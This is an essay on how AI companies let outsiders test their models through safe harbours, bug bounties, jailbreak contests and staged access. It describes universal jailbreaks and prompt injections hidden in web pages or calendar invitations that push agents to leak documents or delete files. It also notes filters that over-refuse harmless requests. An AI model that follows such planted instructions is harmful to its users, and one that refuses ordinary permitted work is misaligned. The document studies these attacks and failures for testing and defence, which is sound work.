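In the first, universities or other trusted bodies vouch for testers before they start. The company gives each body its own access keys, and the body decides which of its researchers may use them and is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. The company would no longer choose individual testers, but it could trace problems to a particular institution.

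In the second, researchers register their plans in advance, with their names, institution, subject and dates. When monitoring flags an account, staff check the register. If the account isn't listed, they can suspend it as usual. If it is, they check that the requests match the plan and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

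Suppose monitoring flags 1,000 accounts in a week and ten belong to registered researchers. Staff would need to look closely at those ten and could treat the other 990 as before. To register, an attacker would have to get a recognised institution to support a false plan, which is much harder than typing "I am a researcher" into a chat window.

Real scientists can be dangerous. Tom's Guide covered a September 2026 report from Anthropic under the headline *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A tester's affiliation is therefore weak evidence of safety when a single answer could help someone build a weapon. But a safe harbour doesn't oblige a company to switch off its filters. The company could keep its strictest blocks on biological weapons for everybody and still promise not to ban a registered tester who triggered one.

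Vouching also leaves out people without an institution, including the artist who tested Midjourney. The Hausa-speaking nurse might work in a small clinic that no AI company has heard of. Longpre and colleagues similarly warned that companies might accept only a few partners and leave out their critics. They suggested starting with a network of universities and non-profits formed with the help of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power with scientists. The appeals route suits the nurse better in principle, but their sketch of it also includes a check on whether the account belongs to a recognised institution.

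No company can promise immunity from criminal law either. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the reason, and only a government can protect researchers who test for them. The proposal was also written around US law. A nurse in Nigeria who uses a consumer Claude account agrees to settle disputes in San Francisco under Californian law, so even a strong legal case could cost her more than she can afford.

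### What has changed since the comparison

Change was slow at first. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Several of them had also worked on the earlier paper, so this was not an independent confirmation.

The clearest advance is HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise published on 20 January 2026 that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms, agrees not to sue or report the researcher, and offers to confirm her good faith if someone else sues. The statement covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include a model giving a wrong dose. It does not make the company the sole judge of good faith.

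That is most of the legal safe harbour proposed in 2024. The statement leaves out the technical half, with no promise about bans, appeals or restored accounts. Waiving the terms removes one ground for a ban, but a company may have others. Anthropic, for instance, can end a consumer subscription for any reason if it refunds the unused part. Researchers must also report their work to the company while its programme is active, so a nurse who went straight to a newspaper would have no protection.

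There is another gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a hospital adopts the statement for a chatbot that runs on Claude. The hospital can authorise tests of its own system, but under HackerOne's text the statement does not bind third parties. If the nurse's prompts set off Anthropic's monitoring, the hospital's promise would not protect her from action by Anthropic.

The leading companies have moved more slowly than HackerOne. In May 2026 the AI safe harbour entry in Anthropic's HackerOne programme was blank. Anthropic still promised not to sue security researchers, but it still decided alone whether they had acted in good faith. The programme excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A made-up dose would be a hallucination, so the nurse's finding falls outside the protection.

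Anthropic does invite reports of such flaws, through an email address for safety problems and a public form, described in its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Participants in its separate bounty for model safety may test but must sign a non-disclosure agreement. A company that invites reports of jailbreaks but forbids people to look for them puts careful researchers in an awkward position, because their reports are also evidence that they broke the rules.

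In 2024 the researchers found no appeals process at Anthropic, but its consumer terms now direct suspended users to one. OpenAI still offers appeals, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. In both cases the appeal goes to the company that imposed the ban, whereas the researchers preferred independent review.

OpenAI's written rules seem to have become more restrictive. In January 2024 the company extended its safe harbour to academic safety research, but by October 2025 its usage policy prohibited unsolicited safety testing. The two are compatible if the safe harbour overrides the prohibition for researchers who qualify, but a student who reads only the usage policy would conclude that she may not test at all.

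Google's latest change limits what users can lose if they are banned from Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Many people use one Google account for email, documents, photographs and AI. In late November 2026 a developer's suspended account caused an outcry among Antigravity users, and some developers wondered whether to keep their main accounts away from Gemini. Google then changed Antigravity's terms so that users who break its rules lose access only to that tool, according to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026). The change does not authorise any testing, but it makes a mistaken ban much less frightening. The new terms apply to Antigravity, so a researcher testing the Gemini chatbot would still be wise to avoid using the account that holds her email.

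## Bug bounties and public contests

Researchers who fear losing their accounts can look for a company that already allows outsiders to test its models. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws within a stated scope, usually with a safe harbour for people who follow its rules. A contest is similar but lasts days or weeks and sets everyone the same tasks. Both can attract people the company would not have thought to invite, such as a nurse who speaks Hausa. But the company still decides which flaws count, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably not pay that nurse for reporting that a model gave the wrong dose of a drug.

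### From report to repair

Companies designed bug bounties for ordinary software flaws. Suppose a student finds that changing a number in a web address opens another customer's conversations with a chatbot. He first checks whether the bounty covers that website. The terms OpenAI posted in 2024 on Bugcrowd, a platform that manages bounties for many companies, allowed testers to test only listed systems and required them to stop as soon as they came across someone else's data. He then reports the exact steps and what an attacker could do with them.

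Reviewers then repeat his steps. They turn down reports they can't reproduce and reports of flaws somebody else found first. If the flaw is real, they rate its severity. OpenAI started from Bugcrowd's standard ratings but could change them at its discretion, and it promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose report it downgraded. The lowest rating, for merely informative findings, earned nothing. The student's flaw would rate highly because it exposes private conversations and takes no skill to exploit.

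Payment depends largely on the severity of the bug, but now also on the quality of the report. In November 2026 OpenAI began to multiply the basic reward for good reports. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company's reasoning is that a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and so helps engineers fix it. In the student's case, engineers would add a check that whoever requests a conversation is the person who had it, then confirm that the student's steps no longer work.

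Publication is the last step, and the 2024 terms required the student to keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team released them. The team aimed to do so within 90 days of the report, but the terms gave him no right to publish if it took longer. OpenAI can also reserve a number for the flaw in CVE, a public catalogue that gives security staff a common name for each flaw. Its policy for these entries is to credit the finder by name or alias on request.

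### Why a wrong dose is hard to process

If the nurse sent the same reviewers her report of a wrong dose, they might reject it at the first check because they couldn't reproduce the error. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong dose in one answer out of 20. A reviewer who asks the question ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only correct doses. Yet if 10,000 parents ask, about 500 will get the wrong dose.

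Bounty rules can make this worse by setting a minimum success rate. OpenAI's public bounty for safety flaws, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), required attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to work at least half the time. The rule keeps out flukes, which would waste engineers' time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay comparing the companies' schemes, calls the threshold far too high, since a terrorist needs a jailbreak to work only once. That objection is right about any attack that can easily be repeated. If an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 15 times has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

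Reviewers would also need many trials to apply the rule fairly. If an attack works half the time on average and they run it ten times, they will see fewer than five successes in 38% of such checks. It would make more sense to consider the success rate together with the harm and the number of people exposed, so that a rare but dangerous error could still qualify.

Jailbreaks are also hard to fix. Engineers can repair the student's flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned in training, and no single line produces it. Engineers can train the model further or add a filter, but a reworded attack may still get through, and a stricter filter may block harmless questions. In 2024, OpenAI gave this as its reason for excluding such problems, writing that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

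It is also unclear what counts as a separate flaw. Suppose the nurse reports a wrong dose of paracetamol, a colleague reports a wrong dose of ibuprofen, and a pharmacist gets the same errors in Yoruba, another Nigerian language. These may be three flaws or one. A company that pays for each report could owe money for thousands of variations of one weakness. If it pays only for the first, nobody has a financial reason to find out how far the weakness extends.

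Some bounties avoid these problems by defining success in advance. The company writes a fixed list of forbidden questions and pays for a universal jailbreak, one that gets the model to answer all of them. Reviewers can then check the answers against the list, and the company doesn't have to pay separately for every dangerous sentence. This is a sensible way to test safeguards against biological weapons, where specialists already know which questions matter most. It wouldn't have found the Hausa flaw unless somebody had already put the dose question on the list.

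### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

The main programmes differ widely in what they cover and how much they pay.

| Programme | What it covers | Top payment | Who may enter | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | The public | With OpenAI's permission |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | The public | With OpenAI's permission |
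| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA, unless Anthropic consents |
| Google, AI products | Attacks on accounts, data and services | $30,000 with bonuses | The public | Reportedly coordinated with Google, with a 90-day period |

OpenAI has raised its payments for security flaws several times. OpenAI (2023) began with rewards of $200 to $20,000, and OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) raised the maximum to $100,000. In November 2026 the company kept that basic maximum for exceptional finds but added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000. The middle of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws also more than quadrupled on average, which matters more to most testers because few will ever earn the maximum. An ordinary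 critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Testers who keep reporting flaws move up a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses. OpenAI also brings in security firms such as Cathedral, and gives Cathedral's researchers access to its models so they can attack OpenAI's own systems.

The separate safety bounty covers harm that doesn't involve a conventional security flaw. For example, hidden text on a web page might make a user's agent send private documents to a stranger. Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that merely make a model rude or produce information anyone could find with a search engine. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top payment as $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with clear steps for fixing them.

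The nurse's best hope is an exception in those rules that lets OpenAI reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A wrong dose clearly meets the first condition. To meet the second, she could propose that the chatbot stop giving doses in Hausa until a pharmacist has checked them. A generous reviewer might accept this, but she can't know whether they will before she does the work.

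OpenAI treats jailbreaks on biological risks separately. In 2025, it offered $25,000 to the first person who found one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* reduced the list to five questions in April 2026 and put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those accepted still sign a non-disclosure agreement.

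Anthropic's jailbreak bounty has grown similarly. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 to attack safeguards it had not yet released, and in 2025 it offered up to $25,000. The May 2026 version of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The program focuses on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trains from a written list of what Claude may and may not discuss. Accepted testers get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced public model with the same filters, so they don't have to pay for thousands of failed attempts.

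Those testers may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it, and they may not reveal the test questions or details of the filters. Anthropic can use and publish everything they submit, indefinitely. Keeping the questions secret is easy to defend, because an attacker could learn from them what is worth knowing. Permanent silence about a jailbreak that no longer works is harder to justify, since other developers could learn from it. Anthropic also opened its bounty for ordinary security flaws to the public in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*.

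Google started a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws under an older scheme. The basic payment depends on both the product and the damage, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, and up to $15,000 in a less prominent one such as AI Studio. Bonuses for unusual or well-written reports raise the maximum to $30,000, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The 90-day period in the table comes from SQ Magazine, which is a weak source.

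Google doesn't reward reports of jailbreaks or prompt injections in themselves, but it does reward reports of some of the harm they cause. For example, hidden text in a calendar invitation could earn the top reward if it makes Gemini delete the victim's files, but nothing if it only makes Gemini say something silly. Google prefers to receive complaints about a model's answers through the feedback tools in each product. These tools record the model and the context, which helps engineers see patterns across many complaints, but users who submit feedback this way have no reason to expect a reply or payment.

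The companies probably pay their highest bounties for software flaws because criminals would buy them too. Nobody else would pay to learn that a model gives the wrong drug dose when asked in Hausa, so a company doesn't have to outbid anyone for that report. The size of a bounty is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a flaw could do to the public.

Advertised maximums are also a poor guide to what testers earn. According to the essay on safety bounties, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports by about the middle of 2026, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. But he or she couldn't rule out low awareness of the bounty or stingy judging, since OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects. Publishing examples with the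 dangerous details removed would let outsiders check, and would save future testers from working on flaws that OpenAI won't pay for.

Invited experts can do much better. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only live hacking event in Tokyo for AI products that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 a report.

### What 60 hours of work is worth

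A tester has to decide whether a prize justifies the time. In a hypothetical case, she has a 5% chance of winning $25,000 and expects to spend 60 hours trying. The attempt is worth $1,250 on average (0.05 × $25,000), or about $21 an hour. A $50,000 prize with the same odds would raise that to about $42 an hour.

If an attempt takes 60 hours and has a one-in-20 chance of winning $25,000, it pays $1,250 on average, but most attempts earn nothing. A tester who makes ten attempts spends 600 hours and has a 60% chance of earning nothing. A security consultant who could charge $150 an hour elsewhere would need a 36% chance of winning for an attempt to pay as well, on average, as ordinary work.

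Competition between testers can reduce a bounty's value to each of them further. OpenAI offered $25,000 for only the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Suppose 100 testers each spend 60 hours and each have a 5% chance of finding one. About five would succeed, but only one would win the full prize, so each tester would have about a 1% chance of winning it and would earn an average of about $4 an hour from it. OpenAI would get 6,000 hours of skilled work for $25,000, plus whatever it chose to pay for partial successes. Anthropic's offer is more generous in this respect because it pays for every new jailbreak.

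At these rates, most participants need another reason to take part. Some have a salary from a university or a security firm, others hope that a win will get them a job, and many enjoy the work. Someone who has already built an attack for a different model may need only a few more hours to adapt it, so the same prize is far more attractive to them. The average of $1,250 would be worth most to people in poorer countries, but they are also the least able to work 60 hours with a 95% chance of earning nothing.

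The nurse has little reason to enter a jailbreak bounty. She has no experience of attacking filters, so her chance of winning might be one in a thousand, which would make her expected earnings about 42 cents an hour. The companies might also reject her application. Her knowledge of Hausa and children's medicines makes her valuable as a tester but doesn't help her win any of these prizes.

### Reports written by AI

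AI tools have reduced the work needed to file a bug bounty report. Suppose a plausible report written with such a tool takes five minutes of the user's time, and 2% of these reports earn $250. The user makes about $60 an hour. If company staff need half an hour to check each report, they spend 25 hours checking reports for every one that earns a reward.

Bounties for ordinary software have already had floods of this kind. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software. In *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, Keverenge (2026) writes that many of the automated submissions were invalid, and that Google had complained in March about reports of bugs that AI had made up. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared scheme for widely used software, also stopped taking new reports because of the surge in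 AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek.

*GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept a public bounty but added a private one in July 2026. A private bounty spares reviewers many junk reports because the company can choose participants with good records. The drawback is that it may exclude a newcomer who has an excellent finding but no record.

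Jailbreak reports could be even harder to sort, since a reviewer may need a biologist to tell whether a dangerous-looking answer is correct. The essay on safety bounties suggests letting a language model grade submissions. That might work for discarding obvious nonsense, but Microsoft's red team found language models unreliable as judges of medical answers. A company that automated the final decision could therefore reject the nurse's report because its grader made the same mistake as its chatbot.

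A company could also charge testers a small deposit and refund it if their report is honest, even if it doesn't win a reward. If all the unrewarded reports in the example were invalid, the user would lose an average of $4.90 a report with a $5 deposit. Since the average reward is $5 a report, the user would keep about 10 cents a report, or $1.20 an hour, and would have little reason to go on. But deposits would also put off students and people without an international bank card, so the company would need to waive them for anyone who had already sent a useful report.

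### 50 minutes at DEF CON

A contest can deal with some of these problems by giving everyone the same tasks and a deadline. The largest early example was the 2023 event at DEF CON, whose organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations with the eight models. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 challenges on subjects including security, misinformation and human rights. Participants didn't know which company's model they were attacking, so they couldn't single out a well-known company.

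If everyone used one full session, the contest produced about 1,900 hours of testing in a weekend. A company would struggle to recruit so many different people through invitations. But a 50-minute session is long enough to try only a few ideas, and participants could earn points faster by repeating an easy trick than by investigating something strange. The contest was therefore better suited to finding common weaknesses than rare ones.

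The organisers later reported that people can get harmful answers without meaning to, because they write to a chatbot more conversationally than to a search engine and include their own assumptions. For example, a parent who writes that a child "usually has two spoonfuls" may get an answer that accepts two spoonfuls as safe. Professional attackers are trying to beat a filter, so they may never think to test such an innocent sentence.

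The DEF CON contest couldn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because its participants were trying to make them fail and were mostly people who attend hacker conferences. The contest also didn't require any company to fix the problems participants found.

### Anthropic's eight levels

In February 2025 Anthropic used a contest for the narrower purpose of testing one set of filters, its Constitutional Classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an open challenge, held from 3 to 10 February, to get past them on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each of eight levels, participants had to get an answer to a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the filters should have blocked. A universal jailbreak would pass all eight with the same technique.

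The filters held for several days before failing. The challenge's 339 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model. Four of them, or their teams, passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one had used a truly universal jailbreak. It paid the winners $55,000 in total, and nearly all participants received nothing. Participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours by the time anyone passed the last level, so the prizes came to less than $15 per hour of work.

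In Anthropic's earlier invited programme, 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of the same filters, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype also refused a great many harmless questions, which made it much harder to get past but too frustrating to sell as a product. The version in the open contest was closer to something customers would accept. It is therefore unclear how much of the contest's success came from opening the test, which may have let in better attackers, and how much came from loosening the filters.

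The contest does show that a company can invite the public to attack its safeguards without serious harm to itself. Anthropic limited the danger by using a demonstration instead of its main product, so a successful attack didn't immediately put the main product's safeguards at risk. It also learned roughly how much work an attack would take. A filter that takes thousands of hours to defeat would stop most casual misuse, though a determined group could still divide the work or copy a successful attack once someone published it.

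The contest tested the filters only against the dangers Anthropic had chosen. A participant who found that Claude gave bad medical advice in another language, for example, would not have advanced past level one.

### Gray Swan's public arena

Gray Swan runs contests on models from several companies at once. In March and April 2025 it held one with several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The targets were 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. An agent might have to help a customer with a purchase while obeying a rule never to reveal another customer's details, and the contestants tried to make it break the rule. The contestants shared about $170,000 in prizes.

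Nearly 2,000 contestants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Every agent broke its rules at least once. The organisers also found that larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and that an attack which worked on one model often worked on others. Companies could therefore learn from failures in their rivals' models. The successes also represent far fewer than 60,000 separate weaknesses, since a contestant could reuse the same trick.

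These results are more than a year old, and agents have improved since. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, recalled that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, some open models from Chinese developers failed within minutes, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's usually lasted many hours but failed within about a day. He told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that leading developers have since made their models substantially more robust. His claim calls for some caution because those developers are Gray Swan's customers, but it fits OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which resisted prompt injection much better than its predecessor.

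On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform, the Arena, with a $300,000 contest, its largest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the developer Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Contestants attacked agents by planting prompt injections in places such as web pages and forum posts. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

Such a test could do real damage if an agent got loose, so Gray Swan ran it in sandboxes, simulated environments cut off from real websites and accounts. Its staff and outside testers first attacked the sandboxes to see whether an agent could escape. A person had to direct every agent in the contest, and Gray Swan would ban anyone who ignored an agent that started doing things it shouldn't. These precautions make the contest much safer than a test on the open internet, but a simulated shop may lack the strange plug-ins and badly written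 pages that cause trouble in a real one.

Attacking an agent also takes more skill than attacking a chatbot did. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company choosing testers by their qualifications would probably have missed. Now contestants may have to build a web page or set up a test environment before they can try an attack. Fredrikson said the pool of capable and willing testers has shrunk. Gray Swan's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking too if the company hadn't worked to keep people interested.

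Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, and certificates that testers can show to employers. The best performers can get invitations to paid work on real systems. Fredrikson thought an undergraduate with no technical training could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. The certificates could partly solve the problem of the 60 unpaid hours, since a tester who wins nothing may still gain a qualification. If all 15,000 members entered and shared the $300,000 equally, each would get $20, so most need some reward other than the prize.

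### Who sets the targets

The sponsors of the 2026 contest focused on hidden instructions, which was reasonable because companies now let agents read email, spend money and act on strangers' web pages. But that choice affects what thousands of people work on. A tester who suspects that an agent treats Nigerian customers worse than American ones can investigate in her spare time, but she won't win a prize for it.

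Sponsors also tend to prefer tasks that are easy to score. A computer can give contestants a quick and fair result on whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but it can't reliably check whether medical advice in Hausa would mislead a worried parent. Public contests may therefore teach companies more about the areas of risk they already measure, while leaving them with almost no information about others.

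Contestants' access is also limited. Fredrikson told Kahn that every model in the public Arena has its safeguards on. Giving thousands of strangers a model that freely helps with weapons would be reckless, but keeping the safeguards on means a public contest can't show how much harm the model could do without them.

Besides its public contests, Gray Swan runs private arenas for the leading AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards. It admits only vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. The public contests can lead talented amateurs into this private work, which is an advantage over recruiting through personal contacts. But once they join a private arena, they are no freer than other invited red-teamers to tell the public what they find.

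A sponsor who wanted to find wrong doses could run a public contest for $30,000, a tenth of the prize money in Gray Swan's contest. That would cover 40 prizes of $500 and $10,000 for pharmacists to check the entries. If each entry took two hours and one in five won, a nurse would earn an average of $50 an hour, more than twice as much as in the biological jailbreak example. The sponsor would have to accept errors that appear only occasionally and let the nurse warn other parents as soon as a pharmacist had confirmed the mistake.

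## Staged access: testing with a small group before wider release

In staged access, a company starts by giving a small group access to a new model, then lets more people in as it learns how the model behaves. A company can do this when it thinks a model is too dangerous for a public contest, which would give thousands of strangers access at once. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both used staged access for models that were good enough at hacking to do serious damage if misused.

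### How access widens

The company chooses a first group, such as 50 organisations it trusts, and decides what result would make it stop. It records what the group asks and how the model responds, and it collects complaints. After some weeks, it checks whether the test has met its conditions for wider release, such as that nobody has got past the filters and that the model has refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. If so, the company admits more people. Otherwise, it repairs the model or the filters and checks again, or takes access away.

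| Who has the model | What the company can newly learn |
|---|---|
| Its own staff | How the model behaves in real work instead of tests |
| A small chosen group | How it behaves on other organisations' systems, and which legitimate work the safeguards block |
| Applicants who pass a check | Whether the check keeps impostors out, and what uses nobody had planned for |
| Everyone | Rare errors, faults in less common languages, and how the safeguards stand up to determined attackers |

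The size of the test group and the length of each stage limit which faults a company can find. If a chatbot recommends a wrong dose in one conversation out of 10,000, a first group that has 2,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of encountering the error. A million conversations after general release would contain about 100 such errors. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), staged releases have no standard timetable, but substantial research on a system's effects takes weeks or months and sometimes years. A company that widens access every fortnight will mostly learn about faults that appear quickly.

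### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

An early and much-debated example was GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. It held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

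*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of those nine months. The company monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and those people seemed to know too little about machine learning to do much. OpenAI attributed the discussion, which had declined by May, to press coverage of the first announcement. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminal groups could have been active where OpenAI couldn't see them.

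OpenAI also made agreements with four research partners. At Cornell, researchers showed people fake news stories picked from GPT-2's best output. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and stories from the two larger models about 75% of the time, close to the score for real *New York Times* articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it picked up the ideology fairly quickly. The partners' work showed that people could misuse GPT-2, though there was little sign on the forums that anyone was doing so.

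Some findings changed with the size of the model, so the early stages were an imperfect guide to the later ones. A simple program for detecting GPT-2's text was right 88% of the time for the smallest model, released in February, but 74% for the largest (guessing would have scored 50%). Testing only the February version would therefore have made people too optimistic about detection. The largest model also responded more readily to a language that doesn't use the Latin alphabet.

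Other people's decisions also affected how much time OpenAI gained. Students in Munich and at Brown University built their own copies of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back the largest version. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group released its model.

### A service instead of files

At each stage OpenAI gave people the model's files, which it could not take back. A leak can also put a model's files permanently out of a company's control. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts.

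Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers keep a model on their own computers and let people use it through a controlled service. The developer decides who may use the model, for what and how often, and prevents users from copying or altering it, since they could otherwise remove those limits. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as an example, because the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. GPT-3 was closer to the idea, because approved users reached it through OpenAI's website and programming interface.

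A company can reverse each stage of a release if it hosts the model itself. If the first group finds that the model will write working attacks on hospital computers, the company can close accounts or add a filter the same day. But hosting also leaves the company in control of everyone's access. Shevlane acknowledged this objection and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers.

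### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. Ordinary safeguards hinder their work because defenders often have to write an attack that exploits a flaw to check whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

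OpenAI tested its models at different access tiers on requests for advanced attacks, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can use, completed 95%.

According to OpenAI's help page, individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Red is for approved organisations, and the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs another approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

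OpenAI has narrowed access in some places as well as widening it. In August it described both the Blue and Red tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as an exception. Newer general models also start with a smaller group. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is working on extending this to Blue users.

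### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. It released Mythos 5 to a similar group in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the public got the same underlying model, released as Fable 5, with safeguards that pass some questions to a weaker model.

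Security workers outside the group noticed the difference in access. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude in April to look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. A new filter blocked the request, while Anthropic gave Mythos to those it had "hand-selected".

In August, Anthropic began offering business customers indirect access to Claude Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers can have Mythos scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They can't give it their own instructions, because Anthropic thinks most of the danger comes from those. This spreads the model's benefits widely, but customers who see only the list can learn very little about how the model might misbehave.

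Direct access widened on 6 October, when Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) added Mythos models and split into three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers | Anthropic, usually within two days |
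| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations whose core work is authorised attacks, with up to 75 users | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

An independent researcher could therefore apply for a Mythos model about six months after the first organisations received one. Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more proof. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates and evidence of recent work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

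Approval can be quick for people with the right documents. A writer at the security website AppSec Santa (2026) reported being blocked by Claude one morning and approved for an earlier version of the programme that afternoon.

### The pause on new releases

On 30 November Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of its most capable new models, called frontier models, until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. He said the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, so staged access now begins inside the company.

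News coverage tended to merge this pause with another decision that Amodei announced the same day, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. The training delay lasts until January, though Anthropic may extend it, while the release pause depends on the quality of the filters. Neither affects the models that customers already use; *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes this about the training delay.

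Anthropic alone decides when the filters are good enough, and Amodei's explanation doesn't give a score they must reach. The pause is still decent evidence that a company will hold back a product at some cost to itself. Investors did not seem to mind, as *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that investors will punish every delay.

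### Fewer attackers and more time

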